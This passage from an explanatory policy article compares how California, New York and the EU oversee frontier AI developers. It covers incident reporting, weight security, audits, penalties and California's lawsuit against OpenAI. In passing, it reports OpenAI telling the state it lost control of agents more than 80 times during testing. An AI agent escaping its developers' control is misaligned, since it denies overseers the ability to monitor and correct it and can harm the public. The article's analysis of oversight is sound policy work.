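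OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report on the July attack, and notified the affected organisations. According to the complaint, it also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

None of these accounts mentions a report to the Office of Emergency Services or the AI Office. OpenAI may still have filed one, since such reports are confidential in both places. The public therefore can't easily tell whether the reporting duties worked in their first major test.

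OpenAI also seems to consider SB 53 inadequate. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company, which had opposed the law, was now asking the state to strengthen it.

### What the authorities and the public can see

The AI Office receives the most information. Signatories must give it their Frameworks unredacted and their Model Reports with only the redactions that national security law requires. They may redact incident reports only to comply with other EU law. The public gets summaries at most.

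A signatory must assess its Framework at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and sooner if an incident suggests that the Framework isn't working. The assessment must record every instance in which the signatory failed to follow the Framework, and why. The Code requires the signatory to send the AI Office its Framework and any updates, but not this assessment, so the AI Office would probably have to ask for it.

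California and New York receive less information than the AI Office and rely partly on what developers publish. Developers may redact their published frameworks, and neither law specifically requires them to show the state the full version. The states do receive incident reports and regular summaries of risk from internal use in confidence, and both laws exempt these from public records requests. S8828 would let New York's office require developers to send it their frameworks directly, which might allow it to ask for fuller versions.

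This secrecy is reasonable because a report that explains how someone stole a model's weights could help others do the same, and companies will write more candidly if competitors can't read their reports. Both states also restrict who in government may read the summaries, because a collection of reports on weaknesses at frontier AI companies would be a valuable target for thieves.

The public will get yearly reports instead, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Each must contain anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. Because so few companies train frontier models, a detailed account would probably identify the company involved, and the states may have to choose between detail and anonymity. California's attorney general must also publish a similar yearly report on whistleblower disclosures. If nobody has to report thefts that cause no injury, these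 reports could truthfully show no thefts in a year when several took place.

### Who checks the claims

Reports are only as good as the developer's knowledge and honesty, so it matters whether anyone else examines its protections. The Code provides for outside examination of misuse safeguards much better than of security. It requires independent tests before release in most cases, and it calls for signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who discovers that a model's refusals are easy to remove can therefore usually tell the public within about six weeks.

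The Code requires outside reviews of weight security only if the developer's internal expertise is inadequate. Any such reviews go into the Model Report, subject to confidentiality agreements, so the report of a company that never commissions one will contain none.

Neither state requires an outside audit. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks and mitigations, but a description of very limited use would probably satisfy California. SB 53 omits the audit requirements that were in SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said in February 2026 that such provisions could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

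An audit would help most where the present rules are weakest. An auditor could compare the developer's list of devices that hold weights with the devices on its network, try to copy a file out, and check the logs for signs of thefts the company had missed or concealed. Such audits would risk teaching auditors how to steal the weights. Governments could reduce this risk by vetting auditors and having them work on the developer's premises, but they couldn't remove it.

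### Powers and penalties

The European Commission has by far the strongest powers of the authorities involved. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 allow it to request documents and information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request that a developer reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers.

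Signatories to the Code have agreed to keep records of each model's architecture, evaluations and misuse safeguards in case the AI Office asks for them. That list omits security, but signatories also agreed to record all processes, measures and key decisions in managing systemic risk, which must include how they protect model weights. The AI Office could therefore ask a signatory to explain, for example, why its Security Goal excludes a particular group of attackers.

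The AI Office's ability to judge the answer depends on its staff. In July 2025 the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter wrote that the office had hired exceptional people but needed many more, and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. They suggested that the EU copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited experts from leading AI companies by paying much more than government normally does.

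The state laws rely on fines. Each state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, doesn't report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Even New York's maximum fine of $3 million for a repeat violation would hardly deter a company that spends billions on training, although the publicity from a lawsuit might deter it.

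Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure. Both laws require them to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty sections cover only large developers. If the theft of a start-up's weights led to a death and the start-up hid the theft, it would break both laws but face no penalty under either. Neither law explicitly empowers the state to inspect a developer's systems, or to make the developer fix its security or withdraw a dangerous model.

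New York's office has some powers that California lacks. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts but not its safeguards or security. The office's power to make rules could matter more. If it required developers to report any theft of weights and explain afterwards how it happened, New York would have a stronger reporting system than California's without new legislation.

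### California's case against OpenAI

California has so far relied on older and broader laws. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence. He said that month that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

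*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large, and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

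A practice can be "unlawful" because it violates another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the second claim. But neither the Associated Press nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions an alleged breach. This is a little surprising, since Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, and SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk. One possible explanation is that under SB 53 he would have to connect those statements to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while the older law has no such threshold.

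The older law also offers better remedies. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and SB 53 provides for neither. The older law's fines are smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It might count many more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement separately. But the order to change practices probably matters most.

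OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The investigation also shows how little a state can learn when it has to ask a company for information. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), quoting the news site CyberScoop, reports that the complaint says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI may have legal grounds for withholding some of the other information. But if the complaint is accurate, the state still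 lacked basic information four months after a widely publicised attack, and it would presumably learn even less about a theft that nobody had announced.

### Could federal law replace the state rules?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override the law or a court could strike it down. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to tell states not to act while passing no rules itself, though he thought SB 53 would make a good national standard.

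SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. California and New York can each let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's own, provided the federal rules are at least about as strict and are meant to address catastrophic risk.

New York would still receive a copy of everything the developer reported to the federal government, but California could accept a federal system that sends it nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services might then learn of an incident at a San Francisco company only if federal or New York officials passed it on.
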